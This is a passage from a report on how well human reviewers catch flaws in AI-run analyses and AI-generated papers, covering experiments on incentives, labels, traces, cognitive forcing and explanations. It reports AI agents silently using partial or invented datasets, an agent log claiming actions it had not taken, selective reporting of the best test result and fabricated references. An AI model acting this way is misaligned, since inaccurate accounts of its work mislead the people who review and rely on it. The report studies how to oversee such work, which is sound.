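The study compared two versions of a model, so it shows that the wrong answers had become harder to recognise, not that people defer to AI. When the researchers trained a model on a less flawed reward, it misled people far less often, which suggests that the problem lies in rewarding whatever persuades the raters. The models are old, and training methods have since changed. Even so, a laboratory that has measured how often its reviewers catch one model's errors shouldn't assume that the rate will hold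 for the next model, which may make fewer errors that are also harder to spot.

### Whether pay makes people check harder

The bonus in *Bias in the Loop* was £0.75 on top of a £1.95 payment, and only the most accurate 10% of participants received it. Beck and colleagues suggest that the bonus may have been too small or seemed out of reach, or that participants were already doing their best on a hard task. A larger bonus wouldn't help participants who didn't know the accounting rule for purchased electricity.

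Marcoccia and colleagues had more success with a different scheme, which paid 10 cents for each right answer, deducted 10 cents for each wrong one and paid nothing for "I don't know". In the experiment where they reminded people of these stakes before every question, the share of correct answers among people with access to AI rose from 11% to 16%. These participants also consulted the AI less, on 4.53 of the six questions instead of 5.27.

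A reviewer can't avoid the AI's answer in this way, because the reviewer's job is to judge it. But pay also helped when the advice appeared automatically, raising the share of correct answers from 7% to 14%.

Financial incentives did not eliminate the loss of accuracy among people with AI. In the experiment with reminders, people playing for money were right 27% of the time without AI and 16% of the time with it. Those without AI answered "I don't know" to 41% of the questions, compared with 8% for those with AI. Under this payment scheme, an answer is worth giving only if it is more likely to be right than wrong, so most people with AI should have declined to answer far more often. Marcoccia and colleagues report a similar result from Shaw and Nave (2026), who found that incentives did not eliminate the loss of accuracy among people who consulted an erring AI.

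The schemes that worked charged people small sums for each error soon after they made it. A scientist who approves a flawed analysis has more at stake, because it could harm their reputation, but they may not learn of the error for years, if ever.

### What an AI label does

Evidence suggests that people are more critical of written work when it is labelled as an AI's, the opposite of what we would expect if they trusted AI in particular. Fiedler and Döpke asked people to evaluate academic texts in German that were labelled as written by a human or an AI. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (Hazra, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) reports that the evaluators consistently favoured texts with a human label over identical texts with an AI label, even when the label was false.

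Hazra and colleagues asked people with relevant expertise to edit the abstract of a scientific paper for submission to a hypothetical conference. Some abstracts were AI-generated and others human-written, and only some of the editors knew which they had. Editors who didn't know the source changed the AI-generated abstracts less than the human-written ones and found them more readable. Editors who knew the source made fewer changes to the human-written abstracts than those who didn't, but changed the AI-generated ones about as much. Knowing the source apparently reassured editors about human writing more than it made them wary of AI writing.

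Neither experiment tested whether an AI label helped people find more errors. Someone who marks down everything with an AI label has a lower response criterion but is no better at telling flawed work from sound work. A label might also make people read more carefully, which would help them find more errors without raising more false alarms. To distinguish these effects, researchers would have to plant errors in identical analyses and vary only the label.

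The preference for human text also doesn't rule out automation bias in data analysis, because many people think humans write better than machines but may well trust machines more with arithmetic.

### How far the results apply to scientists

None of these experiments asked scientists to review a complete analysis in their own field. Hazra and colleagues' participants were the closest match, but the experiment was about editing, and an abstract can read well and still report a wrong result.

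Scientists should do better than online participants on errors that require subject knowledge. Someone who works with an assay knows that reagent kits differ, just as an emissions accountant would have known how to treat purchased electricity. Scientists can also open the raw data and spend an afternoon on an analysis, whereas Kaufman and colleagues' programmers spent about two minutes on each assertion.

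Experience helped less than one might hope. Kaufman and colleagues found no evidence that general programming experience, skill in Python or familiarity with AI tools made people more accurate. The doctors had medical degrees and training in the faults of language models. Neither group had much of the long experience that scientists have in their own field with a particular kind of data and what usually goes wrong with it. Whether that experience makes reviewers more accurate is an open question.

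The experiments also made errors easier to find. Half the assertions were incorrect, as were four of the seven emissions figures and three of the six altered recommendations, while only one in ten of the hypothetical laboratory's analyses is flawed. People tend to miss more errors when errors are rare. The participants had nothing else to do, and those in the assertion and emissions studies were asked directly whether a specific item was correct. A scientist reviewing an AI-run analysis has to work out which of its hundreds of steps to question, usually between other jobs.

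A laboratory therefore can't use 49% as an estimate of its own hit rate, or even know whether its own rate is higher or lower. It has better reason to distrust its reviewers' confidence, because the same problem appeared among programmers judging assertions, developers writing security code and members of the public answering questions about films. The survey by O'Brien and colleagues suggests that researchers have this problem too.

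## Flawed AI-generated research that passed human review

The best-documented cases of reviewers accepting flawed AI-generated research come from machine-learning conferences in 2025. Nobody planted the errors, so someone had to find them after the reviewers approved the papers.

### A workshop paper with overlapping data

The AI Scientist-v2 is a system of AI agents that proposes a hypothesis, runs experiments and writes a paper about them. Sakana AI, a Japanese company, developed it with university researchers. Yamada, Lange and colleagues submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), with the organisers' permission (*The AI Scientist-v2*, 2025). The reviewers knew that some of the workshop's 43 submissions might be AI-generated, but not which ones.

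Two of the papers scored too low for acceptance. The third scored 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, above the threshold. The developers withdrew it, as agreed beforehand, so the organisers never made a final decision. The organisers confirmed that they would probably have accepted it, according to the Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist*.

The paper was about helping a neural network solve arithmetic expressions it hadn't seen before. The method penalised the network during training for large changes in its internal representation from one symbol to the next. In the system's experiments, the penalty produced no significant improvement.

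When Yamada and colleagues examined the code, they found an overlap of about 57% between the training and test data. A network can get a repeated expression right by remembering it, so the test partly measured memory. Suppose 570 of 1,000 test expressions also appear in the training data, and the network gets all of those right with or without the penalty. If it gets 50% of the 430 new expressions right without the penalty and 60% with it, its overall scores are 78.5% and 82.8%. The overlap has then reduced a gain of 10 percentage points to 4.3, which is a serious problem for a paper claiming that a method doesn't help. Yamada and colleagues say only that the overlap could significantly affect the reliability of the results.

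They found other faults too. One figure contradicted the text by showing that a network with an extra component called attention clearly outperformed the standard one. A caption misinterpreted another graph. The paper credited a well-known type of network to a 2016 textbook instead of the 1997 article that introduced it. Its description of the penalty could make readers think the penalty applied to the network's hidden states (its running memory of the sequence), when the code applied it to the input embeddings (the numbers that represent each symbol).

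At least one reviewer seems to have been misled by that description. Two of the three reviewers allowed the developers to publish their reviews. One summarised the method as penalising changes in the hidden state, gave the paper a 7, and was "confident but not absolutely certain" of that assessment. The other chose a confidence rating meant for reviewers who had quite likely misunderstood central parts of the paper. Neither mentioned the overlap or the contradictory figure.

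These two omissions have different explanations. The figure was in the paper, so a careful reader could have compared it with the text. The overlap was a fault in the code and data. According to tests of AI research systems summarised in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (Mo, 2026), such faults are easy to overlook in a finished paper.

It is debatable whether the reviewers should have rejected the paper. The developers knew about the faults and still considered it technically sound and a borderline accept for the workshop, though not good enough for the main conference. They had an obvious interest in thinking so, but workshops have lower standards. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) puts acceptance rates at 60–70% for workshops like this one and 20–30% for the main conferences.

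### Carl's papers

Carl is an AI research system built by a company called the Autoscience Institute. Reviewers for the same year's ICLR accepted three of Carl's four papers without knowing that an AI had written them, according to Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research*. Unlike Sakana, Autoscience did not tell the conference's leaders in advance, an ICLR spokesperson confirmed in TechCrunch's *Academics accuse AI startups of co-opting peer review for publicity* (2025).

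The acceptances are less impressive than they sound. AI News (2025) reports that Carl's papers were in the Tiny Papers track, which Sakana AI describes as having lower requirements than most ICLR workshops. Sakana AI also says that the average recommendation for another group's partly AI-generated papers in that track was to reject, but the organisers accepted them. It says that people wrote those papers' related-work sections and edited the citations. Sakana AI doesn't name the group, but the description fits Autoscience. Sakana AI is a competitor, although it cites the other group's own technical report. *Startup Autoscience says its AI agent Carl just wrote the first academically* (Buntz, 2025) reports that Autoscience later claimed a full-length workshop paper that needed only minor human edits.

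None of these accounts describes a specific flaw in Carl's papers. They are evidence that reviewers can accept AI-written work without realising that AI wrote it, but not that the reviewers accepted wrong results.

### References to papers that don't exist

Fabricated references are much easier to document than flawed analyses. Anyone can look up whether a cited paper exists, but an outsider usually needs expertise, and often the data, to show that an analysis is wrong.

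GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection tools, scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted by the 2025 Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS). Its staff checked each reference the software flagged and found 100 fabricated references in 53 papers, according to *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026). Three to five experts had reviewed each paper. *GhostCite* (2026) gives an example from the conference, a reference to an article on watermarking source code by "Alex Brown and James Wilson" in the "Journal of Software Engineering". Searches of the major databases did not find the article.

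The NeurIPS board said it had asked reviewers to flag hallucinations (Goldman, 2026, *NeurIPS, one of the world’s top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*). But NeurIPS received 21,575 valid submissions to its main track in 2025, and looking up every reference by hand is tedious.

In *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) used their own software to count references to non-existent works and references with substantially wrong author lists. About one in twenty of the 2025 papers at NeurIPS and at USENIX Security, a computer-security conference, had at least two likely fabrications. This rate is higher than GPTZero's, which found at least one in only about 1% of the NeurIPS papers it scanned.

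Neither figure is exact, because automated checks can mistake real references for fake ones. In an audit of AI survey papers, *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) attributes only 5.1% of the flagged references to pure hallucination. Another 78.5% were real papers whose citations the software had garbled while extracting text from PDFs. Russinovich and colleagues reduced this risk by searching the web for any reference they couldn't find in the databases. An untraceable reference also wasn't necessarily invented by an AI. *GhostCite* includes one from USENIX Security 2022, held before ChatGPT's release.

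Conference organisers disagree about how serious incorrect references are. The NeurIPS board said that they don't necessarily invalidate a paper's content, since an author may have given a language model a partial description of a real paper and asked it to format the citation. The organisers of the 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) were much stricter. They rejected submissions after reviewers identified many non-existent references. During the final checks, they found more than 100 accepted papers with the same problem and rejected those too, after experts had confirmed each flagged reference. ACL (2026) later decided that authors of these papers must go through the normal resubmission process.

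Fabricated references in ACL's earlier proceedings may help explain the strictness. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers with such references at three language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent conference.

A fabricated reference is weak evidence that the experiments were unsound, as the NeurIPS board says, but it shows that nobody checked at least one part of the paper. A laboratory that finds one in an AI-written report therefore has good reason to check the rest more carefully.

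Retraction Watch (2026) reports that a librarian looked up the 14 references in an article in *Digestive Diseases and Sciences* and found that 12 didn't exist. The author said they had submitted the references in error. Retraction Watch notes that nonexistent references often come from language models, but the author did not confirm that these did.

Errors in AI-run analyses are harder to trace than fabricated references. Russinovich and colleagues could scan a conference's references for about four cents a paper, while the developers of the AI Scientist had to examine code to find the overlapping data. An author who corrects or retracts a paper may describe the mistake as a coding error without mentioning that an AI agent wrote the code. The large number of fabricated references on record therefore doesn't mean they are more common than faulty analyses.

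### Who could have deferred to the AI

Automation bias requires a reviewer to believe that an output came from an automated system. Carl's reviewers didn't know they were reviewing an AI's work, so they can't have deferred to an AI. The workshop's reviewers knew that AI had written at most 3 of the 43 submissions, so they had little reason to treat any given paper as an AI's work. Most reviewers of papers with fabricated references also had little reason to do so, though a few may have suspected that the authors had used a chatbot. These cases show weaknesses in ordinary peer review, which would also let through similar mistakes by people.

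Unlike reviewers, an author who pastes a chatbot's reference list into a paper knows where it came from. An author who doesn't look up any of the references is probably complacent, given how often language models invent them. An author who searches for one, finds nothing and keeps it because the chatbot's answer sounded confident shows automation bias in the strict sense. However, some authors may expect a few references to be wrong and submit the paper anyway, relying on reviewers not to check rather than on the AI to be right.

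The fabricated references alone can't show which of these happened. Aaron Tay, a data services librarian, cites a survey in *GhostCite* in which 41.5% of 97 researchers said they copied entries in BibTeX, a standard reference format, without checking them. This suggests that carelessness is common, but people also copy BibTeX from publishers' websites and search engines, so the figure doesn't measure trust in AI.

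Unlike the conference reviewers, a laboratory's internal reviewers know, as the author does, that an AI ran the analysis. The conference cases therefore can't show how strongly internal reviewers will defer to the AI, but they do show that a laboratory shouldn't count on a journal's reviewers to catch what its own reviewers miss.

### A review that rejected the AI's work

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, describe a review that went better. They gave an AI agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public, so the agent couldn't look up the answers. For each question, it had six days, $3,000 of model usage and additional computing power. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded its work as they would a conference submission, knowing that an AI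 had written it.

Both papers were rejected, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents failed mainly in their choice of experiments and in what they concluded from them. They ran hundreds of experiments, solved almost every technical problem without help and, as far as Kirgis and colleagues could tell, didn't misrepresent their results.

In one paper, the agent studied how to detect when the data given to a model no longer resemble the data it was built for. It tried a handful of signals from inside the model, found that none worked well, and concluded that no such signal would help. Viet Nguyen, who had worked on the same question, called this "a huge leap". He also saw that the paper added little to two earlier studies. David Africa, reviewing the other paper, objected that the agent seemed to have hand-picked the personality traits it tested and that one of its measures might be circular.

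Both reviewers had spent months on the question before they saw the agent's answer. They knew the relevant literature and recognised the agent's first hypotheses as similar to their own early ideas, so they were in a good position to see where the agent had given up too soon. They also had a personal interest in the answer. Kirgis and colleagues estimate that reviewing in this depth takes days.

Conference organisers use software to match thousands of papers with reviewers, who often know little about the specific topic. NeurIPS asks reviewers to examine the core arguments but not to verify every line. In 2014 and 2021, it had two committees review the same papers to see how consistent their decisions were. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the papers, and Kirgis and colleagues report that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process were rerun.

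Still, the study is weak evidence that expert reviewers catch more flaws in AI-generated work, because these papers were easy to reject. Both were badly written, and both exceeded the NeurIPS page limit, which would have disqualified them before review. Kirgis and colleagues did not compare the authors' verdicts with those of ordinary conference reviewers on the same papers, so nobody knows whether a typical panel would have accepted either.

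The study included no sound paper, so a false alarm rate can't be calculated either. A reviewer who rejected everything written by an AI would have given the same two verdicts. The reviewers don't seem to have done that, since both praised the literature reviews and found some minor results interesting. But they may have preferred their own approach to the question. They also co-authored the study, and some of its lead researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help.

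For a laboratory, the closest equivalent is a scientist who has already worked on the same question with similar data. Few of the 200 analyses in the hypothetical laboratory will have such a reviewer, and nobody can spend days on each. It would make sense to reserve these reviewers for the analyses that would do the most harm if wrong.

### Why the known cases give no failure rate

Suppose that within a year the hypothetical laboratory discovers 3 of the 12 flawed analyses it approved, perhaps because collaborators can't reproduce them. It now knows of 11 flawed analyses, including the 8 its reviewer caught. It might calculate a hit rate of 8 out of 11, or 73%, when the real rate is 8 out of 20, or 40%.

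The problem can get worse as the number of analyses grows. In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) considers V outputs, each with a probability p of containing an error, and reviewers who detect an error with probability d. The reviewers catch Vpd errors and miss Vp(1 − d). If the laboratory doubles its output from 200 to 400 analyses without giving the reviewer more time, the detection rate might fall from 40% to 20%. The reviewer would still catch 8 flawed analyses, but out of 40 instead of 20, so the number missed would rise from 12 to 32 while the number caught stayed the same.

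For published research, even the number of flawed submissions is unknown. Suppose 12 flawed AI-generated papers were discovered after acceptance. The invented figures below are all consistent with that number.

| Flawed AI-generated submissions | Share that reviewers accepted | Flawed papers accepted | Share of those discovered later | Known cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 10% | 40 | 30% | 12 |
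| 400 | 60% | 240 | 5% | 12 |
| 40 | 60% | 24 | 50% | 12 |

Reviewers in the first row catch most flawed papers, while those in the other two miss most of them.

Developers' reports of acceptances don't show how often AI-generated papers pass review. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a company can submit many such papers and announce only the ones that reviewers accept. Yamada and colleagues disclosed their three submissions, but they had chosen three ideas from about forty, run the system several times on each and submitted the best paper from each set. They wanted to find out whether the system could produce at least one paper that passed review, not how often it would.

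The scans for fabricated references are better in one respect, because they cover nearly all of a conference's accepted papers. They show roughly how many published papers contain fabricated references, but not how many such papers reviewers stopped. NeurIPS accepted about 24.5% of main-track submissions, according to Goldman. If reviewers had ignored references completely, and fabricated ones were equally common in accepted and rejected papers, the 53 accepted papers with fabricated references would imply about 216 affected submissions, about 163 of them rejected for unrelated reasons. Counting those rejections as catches would give a hit rate of 75%, even though no reviewer had noticed a fabricated reference.

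Calculating a real failure rate would require a record of every submission, including rejected ones, and an independent check of each for flaws. Agents4Science's *Paper Submissions* site has some of this. It is set up to list accepted and rejected papers, with ratings of how much of each stage of the work an AI did and audits of the code. But AI agents do the audits and may miss flaws, so people would have to check at least a sample of the papers that passed.

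## Choosing what the reviewer sees, and in what order

The conference reviewers who missed the AI Scientist's overlapping data were judging a manuscript. A laboratory reviewing its own agent's work can give reviewers much more, including the trace, which records what the agent did. The laboratory can also choose when reviewers see the agent's answer and whether an explanation comes with it.

### The paper alone, or the code and logs too

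Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, measured how much the trace helps in detecting faults. They tested for four faults in projects from two AI research systems, Agent Laboratory and the AI Scientist-v2: choosing unsuitable benchmarks (standard test datasets), letting test data leak into training, using misleading measures of performance, and running several experiments but reporting only the one with the best test result. For each fault, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had it. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged the projects, so the results are not direct evidence about human reviewers.

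| Fault | Paper alone: caught | Paper alone: wrongly flagged | With logs and code: caught | With logs and code: wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable benchmarks | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Leaked test data | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Misleading measures | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Selective reporting | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |
| All four | 47% | 44% | 78% | 30% |

Given only the paper, the model flagged sound projects almost as often as flawed ones, so it was close to guessing. The logs and code helped it tell them apart, rather than just making it flag more projects. At the same rates, the hypothetical laboratory's reviewer would catch about 9 of the 20 flawed analyses from reports alone and wrongly flag 80 sound ones. With logs and code, the reviewer would catch 16 and wrongly flag 54, which is still a lot of rechecking.

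Some faults leave no sign in a paper. In one run, Agent Laboratory tested its method on only part of the dataset, and in another it made up its own dataset. Neither paper mentioned this. Selective reporting is just as hard to see, because a paper that describes only the best experiment looks the same however many others were run. To test for it, Luo and colleagues gave the AI Scientist-v2 sets of five candidate experiments and reversed their test results, so that the candidate with the worst training and validation results had the best test result. The system picked that candidate in 49% of trials, but never when the test results were in their original order. A reviewer therefore needs to see the abandoned runs as well as the reported one.

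The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of the trace. Leaks and misleading measures were rare or absent in the systems' own work, so the researchers planted some by hand. They describe planting the leaks by changing the code and the matching logs, but not the paper. If the papers stayed the same, no reader could have found the leaks from the papers alone. The researchers also provided the logs and code together, so the overall figures don't show which helped more. And a language model can read hundreds of pages of logs without getting bored, as a human reviewer might.

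### What people find in a trace

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and produces a trace of its steps, with summaries and screenshots.

In the first study, participants gave the agent tasks and decided whether to accept the results. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts were wrong. In six, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. In another task, a participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to an online order and believed it, although only two were in the cart. A log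 is the agent's account of what it did, and it can be wrong in the same way as a report. For a data analysis, rerunning the code on the raw data gives better evidence than reading the log.

Participants found the traces long and repetitive, so the second study tried three ways of condensing them. People judged finished answers, two-thirds of which were wrong. They caught 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written summary linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of requirements for a correct answer plus a list of the agent's assumptions. Each display was tested on different tasks, so these results are weak evidence that one display works better than another.

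Several people who accepted wrong answers said that the agent's process looked reasonable, and one wrote that they "could follow a similar process". But an agent can follow a sensible plan and still misread a number along the way. The position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reports a similar habit among experienced developers, who treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. In the confounded drug experiment, the plan "compare protein levels in treated and untreated samples" is reasonable but doesn't reveal the confound.

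For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the checklist and assumptions with links into the full trace. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the original display and four with the new one, with about five minutes for each answer. Half the answers were wrong. Participants took an average of 230 seconds to catch a wrong answer with the new display, compared with 271 seconds with the original. Their verdicts were right 77% of the time with the new display and 73% with the original, which the researchers don't regard as a meaningful improvement.

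That small gain came entirely from rejecting fewer right answers. The published averages imply that people rejected two right answers with the old display and none with the new one, but caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either. Their confidence when they accepted a wrong answer rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale with the new display. All of these figures are rough because there were so few participants, but a laboratory that judged the new display by review times and a satisfaction survey would have called it a success.

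The checklist's green ticks may have contributed to the false confidence. The researchers ticked a requirement whenever the trace stated that the agent had met it, even if the agent hadn't, so the display repeated the agent's claims in a more convincing form. A laboratory could leave the boxes empty for the reviewer to tick, or have a program fill them by testing the data directly.

The list of assumptions seems worth keeping. In the drug experiment, the line "assumes that samples processed on different days are comparable" would prompt most scientists to check the sample sheet. However, an agent that never considered the processing dates won't list that assumption, so reviewers can't treat the list as complete.

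### Source material or a verdict on it

A reviewer can also get help finding the relevant evidence. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recruited 162 people online in the United States to check facts that an AI had extracted from three news articles about conservation research. The researchers had replaced about 30% of the answers with plausible false ones. One group could open the full article. Another saw the three paragraphs that a standard search algorithm rated most similar to the answer. The third saw a language model's explanation of the answer.

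| What people saw | Time per correct judgement | Overall accuracy | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 seconds | 86% | 74% | 9% |
| Three paragraphs | 33 seconds | 83% | 81% | 16% |
| AI explanation | 25 seconds | 81% | 41% | 2% |

The last two columns are calculated from the published accuracy and acceptance rates, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who saw the explanation missed more than twice as many wrong answers as either other group.

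In the signal detection model, the curves for right and wrong answers are between 1.8 and 2.0 standard deviations apart in all three groups. The explanation mainly raised people's response criterion and barely changed their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. In a laboratory where only one analysis in ten is flawed, the same rates would give an accuracy of 89% with the full source, 84% with paragraphs and 92% with the explanation, so the explanation would look best despite having by far the worst hit rate.

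The explanation in this experiment was close to a worst case. Irons and colleagues prompted the model to justify each answer, but told participants that a different AI would check the answer and say whether it was correct. The model sometimes argued against a false answer despite this prompt. A critic that looks for faults might do better. The participants were also members of the public reading about grouse and other wildlife, and had little reason to care about the dataset.

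Selected paragraphs can also leave out something important, because the algorithm chose text that resembled the answer and could easily miss what the answer omitted. For answers that required people to combine information from across the article, accuracy was highest with the full text, although its advantage over the selected paragraphs was not statistically significant. A laboratory that gives reviewers extracts should therefore let them open the rest. If reviewers never open it, or if the flaws found later were mostly outside the extracts, the selection is too narrow.

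### Making people think before they see the answer

According to Mitchell and colleagues, people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own. Cognitive forcing is meant to prevent this by making people think for themselves.

Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forcing designs, which delay an AI's suggestion or show it only on request. In the experiment, 199 people recruited online saw pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI correctly identified the ingredient to remove in 75% of cases. Some participants worked alone, and others saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. The rest either chose first and could revise their choice after seeing the suggestion, waited 30 seconds for it, or saw it only if they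 clicked a button.

On questions where the AI was wrong, a forcing design helped, but people working without the AI still did much better. They removed the right ingredient 49% of the time, compared with 27% for people with a forcing design and 8% for people who saw the AI's suggestion immediately. Forcing also reduced the share who followed the AI's wrong choice from 64% to 48%.

Across all the questions, people removed the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing and 56% without it, which was not a significant difference. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, these averages imply that forcing lowered performance from about 72% to 67% on the questions where the AI was right. Some people had become more sceptical of good suggestions as well as bad ones. Forcing may still suit a laboratory where missed errors do far more harm than false alarms.

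Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between the three forcing designs, so their experiment gives a laboratory no reason to prefer one. It does suggest that committing to an answer before seeing the AI's isn't enough. If the people who chose first did about as well alone as the unaided group, and then finished near the 27% average for the forcing designs, many of them must have given up a right answer after seeing the AI's wrong one. The review process needs to give weight to a reviewer's first answer, for example by requiring a reason for changing it.

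People didn't find the task harder with forcing, but they rated the system as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64). When the AI was wrong, people generally performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least. If a laboratory lets its reviewers vote on the interface, they may therefore reject the version that would help them catch the most errors.

The benefit also depended on the person. The researchers split participants by "need for cognition", a questionnaire score for how much someone enjoys demanding thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing helped both groups find the right ingredient to remove, from 8% to 29% of the time in the high group and from 9% to 26% in the low group. But only the high group became significantly better at also choosing the best replacement, from 2% to 11%. Scientists probably score high on such a questionnaire, but they may not enjoy thinking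 hard about someone else's data late in the day.

Each of these designs can become a formality. A reviewer can answer email during a compulsory delay. If reviews take longer but reviewers make no more notes and ask no more questions, the delay is wasted. A reviewer given a button can click it at once, and the software can record how quickly. A reviewer who has to commit to an answer first can enter something vague, or look up the agent's answer and copy it.

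### Explanations that make checking cheaper

Irons and colleagues' result fits a pattern in earlier research. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reviews experiments in which people and AI were about equally accurate, so people gained little by deferring to the AI. Explanations tended to make people agree with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. When it was wrong, they did worse than if they had worked without it.

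Vasconcelos and colleagues suspected that these explanations took too much work to check. If verifying an explanation is about as hard as doing the task, someone who wants to save effort will either ignore the AI or accept its answer. An explanation should help only if it makes checking much easier than starting from scratch.

They tested this in five maze experiments with 731 online participants. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI suggested one and was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall. Checking the path for a crossed wall is far easier than solving a large maze.

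In small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong suggestions. In the largest mazes, which had 50 squares on each side, people who saw the path accepted fewer of them. Later experiments varied the explanation. Written directions such as "left, up, right" contain the same path but are tedious to follow, and explanations that were easier to check reduced acceptance of wrong suggestions more. A larger reward for accuracy also reduced it.

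Whether a check is worth a reviewer's time depends on how long it takes. Suppose one analysis in ten is flawed, a check finds half the flaws, and finding one saves the reviewer 20 hours of later work. The check then saves an average of 0.1 × 0.5 × 20 = 1 hour. A reviewer who considers only their own time will skip it if it takes two hours and do it if it takes ten minutes. But a missed flaw may waste far more of colleagues' time than of the reviewer's, so even a two-hour check can be worthwhile for the laboratory. A quicker check is more likely to be worthwhile for both.

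In the maze explanations, every wrong suggestion came with a path that visibly broke a rule. A language model can defend a wrong analysis in a smooth paragraph that need not contain any visible error. This may also be why accurate comments on AI-written assertions did not help programmers judge them.

In the drug experiment, the agent might explain that it chose a t-test because it was comparing the averages of two independent groups. The explanation is true, but the reviewer learns nothing about the batches from it. A short script could instead count the samples by treatment and date.

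| | Monday | Thursday |
|---|---|---|
| Treated | 12 | 0 |
| Untreated | 0 | 12 |

The two zeros are as easy to spot as a path through a wall, and a reviewer can see in seconds that the comparison can't separate the drug from the reagent kit. The script has to read the sample sheet itself, because a table typed by the agent would be one more claim to check. Someone also has to think of counting by date beforehand. A laboratory could write a set of these scripts for its usual experiments and run them on every analysis.

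An agent can also leave its explanations deliberately incomplete. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and another 210 corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations made people less likely to accept the AI's wrong suggestions, presumably because they had to work out the missing part themselves. For a scientific analysis, an agent might list the exclusion rules and leave the reviewer to calculate how many samples should remain.

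A helpful explanation should lead reviewers to reject more flawed analyses without rejecting many more sound ones. If they approve more of both, the explanation is persuading them without helping them spot flaws.

### Comparing a regression with the reviewer's own plan

One procedure combines these ideas. The reviewer writes down what the analysis should look like before opening the agent's version, then accounts for every difference. None of the experiments above tested this procedure, but it commits the reviewer to an expectation and turns a vague request to "check the analysis" into a series of small comparisons.

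Suppose a laboratory asks an agent whether a supplement lowers blood pressure. The data cover 240 patients at four clinics. The reviewer first receives the study protocol, the raw data and a description of the columns, and writes:

- **Model:** blood pressure at 12 weeks, explained by treatment, starting pressure and clinic.
- **Exclusions:** 18 patients with no reading at 12 weeks, and 8 others who changed their blood-pressure medication.
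- **Sample size:** 240 − 18 − 8 = 214.
- **Coefficients:** six, namely an intercept, one for treatment, one for starting pressure and three for the clinics, since the model compares three of them with the fourth.

Subtracting the number of coefficients from the sample size gives 208 residual degrees of freedom, which most statistical packages print with a regression. The reviewer then opens the agent's analysis, ideally with the direction of the result still hidden.

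| | Reviewer expected | Agent used | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 214 | 197 | 5 had withdrawn consent; 12 had no smoking status on file |
| Outcome | Pressure at 12 weeks | Change in pressure | Equivalent for this purpose |
| Clinic | Four categories | A number from 1 to 4 | Agent's mistake |
| Residual degrees of freedom | 208 | 193 | Follows from the other rows |

The agent correctly excluded five patients who had withdrawn consent, which the reviewer had overlooked. But it should not have dropped the other twelve. It had deleted every row with a blank in any column, including smoking status, which the model doesn't use. Someone who began with the agent's report would have read that 197 patients were eligible, and would have had nothing to compare that number with.

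The different outcome is harmless. The reviewer's model is Y = a + τT + βB plus the clinic terms, where Y is the final pressure, B is the starting pressure and T is treatment. Subtracting B from both sides gives Y − B = a + τT + (β − 1)B plus the same clinic terms. Only the coefficient of B changes, so the treatment effect, τ, is the same in both models.

The agent's model wrongly treats the clinic numbers as quantities, when they are only labels. This forces clinic 4 to differ from clinic 1 by exactly three times as much as clinic 2 does. The output looks normal, except that it has four coefficients instead of six. After the agent corrects both mistakes, the analysis should have 209 patients, six coefficients and 203 residual degrees of freedom.

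The same method could expose the confounding in the drug experiment. A reviewer who writes down a model with treatment and batch will expect three coefficients, including the intercept. The output will have only two usable ones, whether the agent left out the batch or the software dropped it. But a reviewer who doesn't know that batches matter will write down the same incomplete model as the agent and see no discrepancy, so a colleague who knows the assay may need to write the plan.

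At half an hour per analysis, the procedure would take 100 hours a year for all 200. A laboratory could use the full version for the most important analyses and ask for only the model and sample size on the rest.

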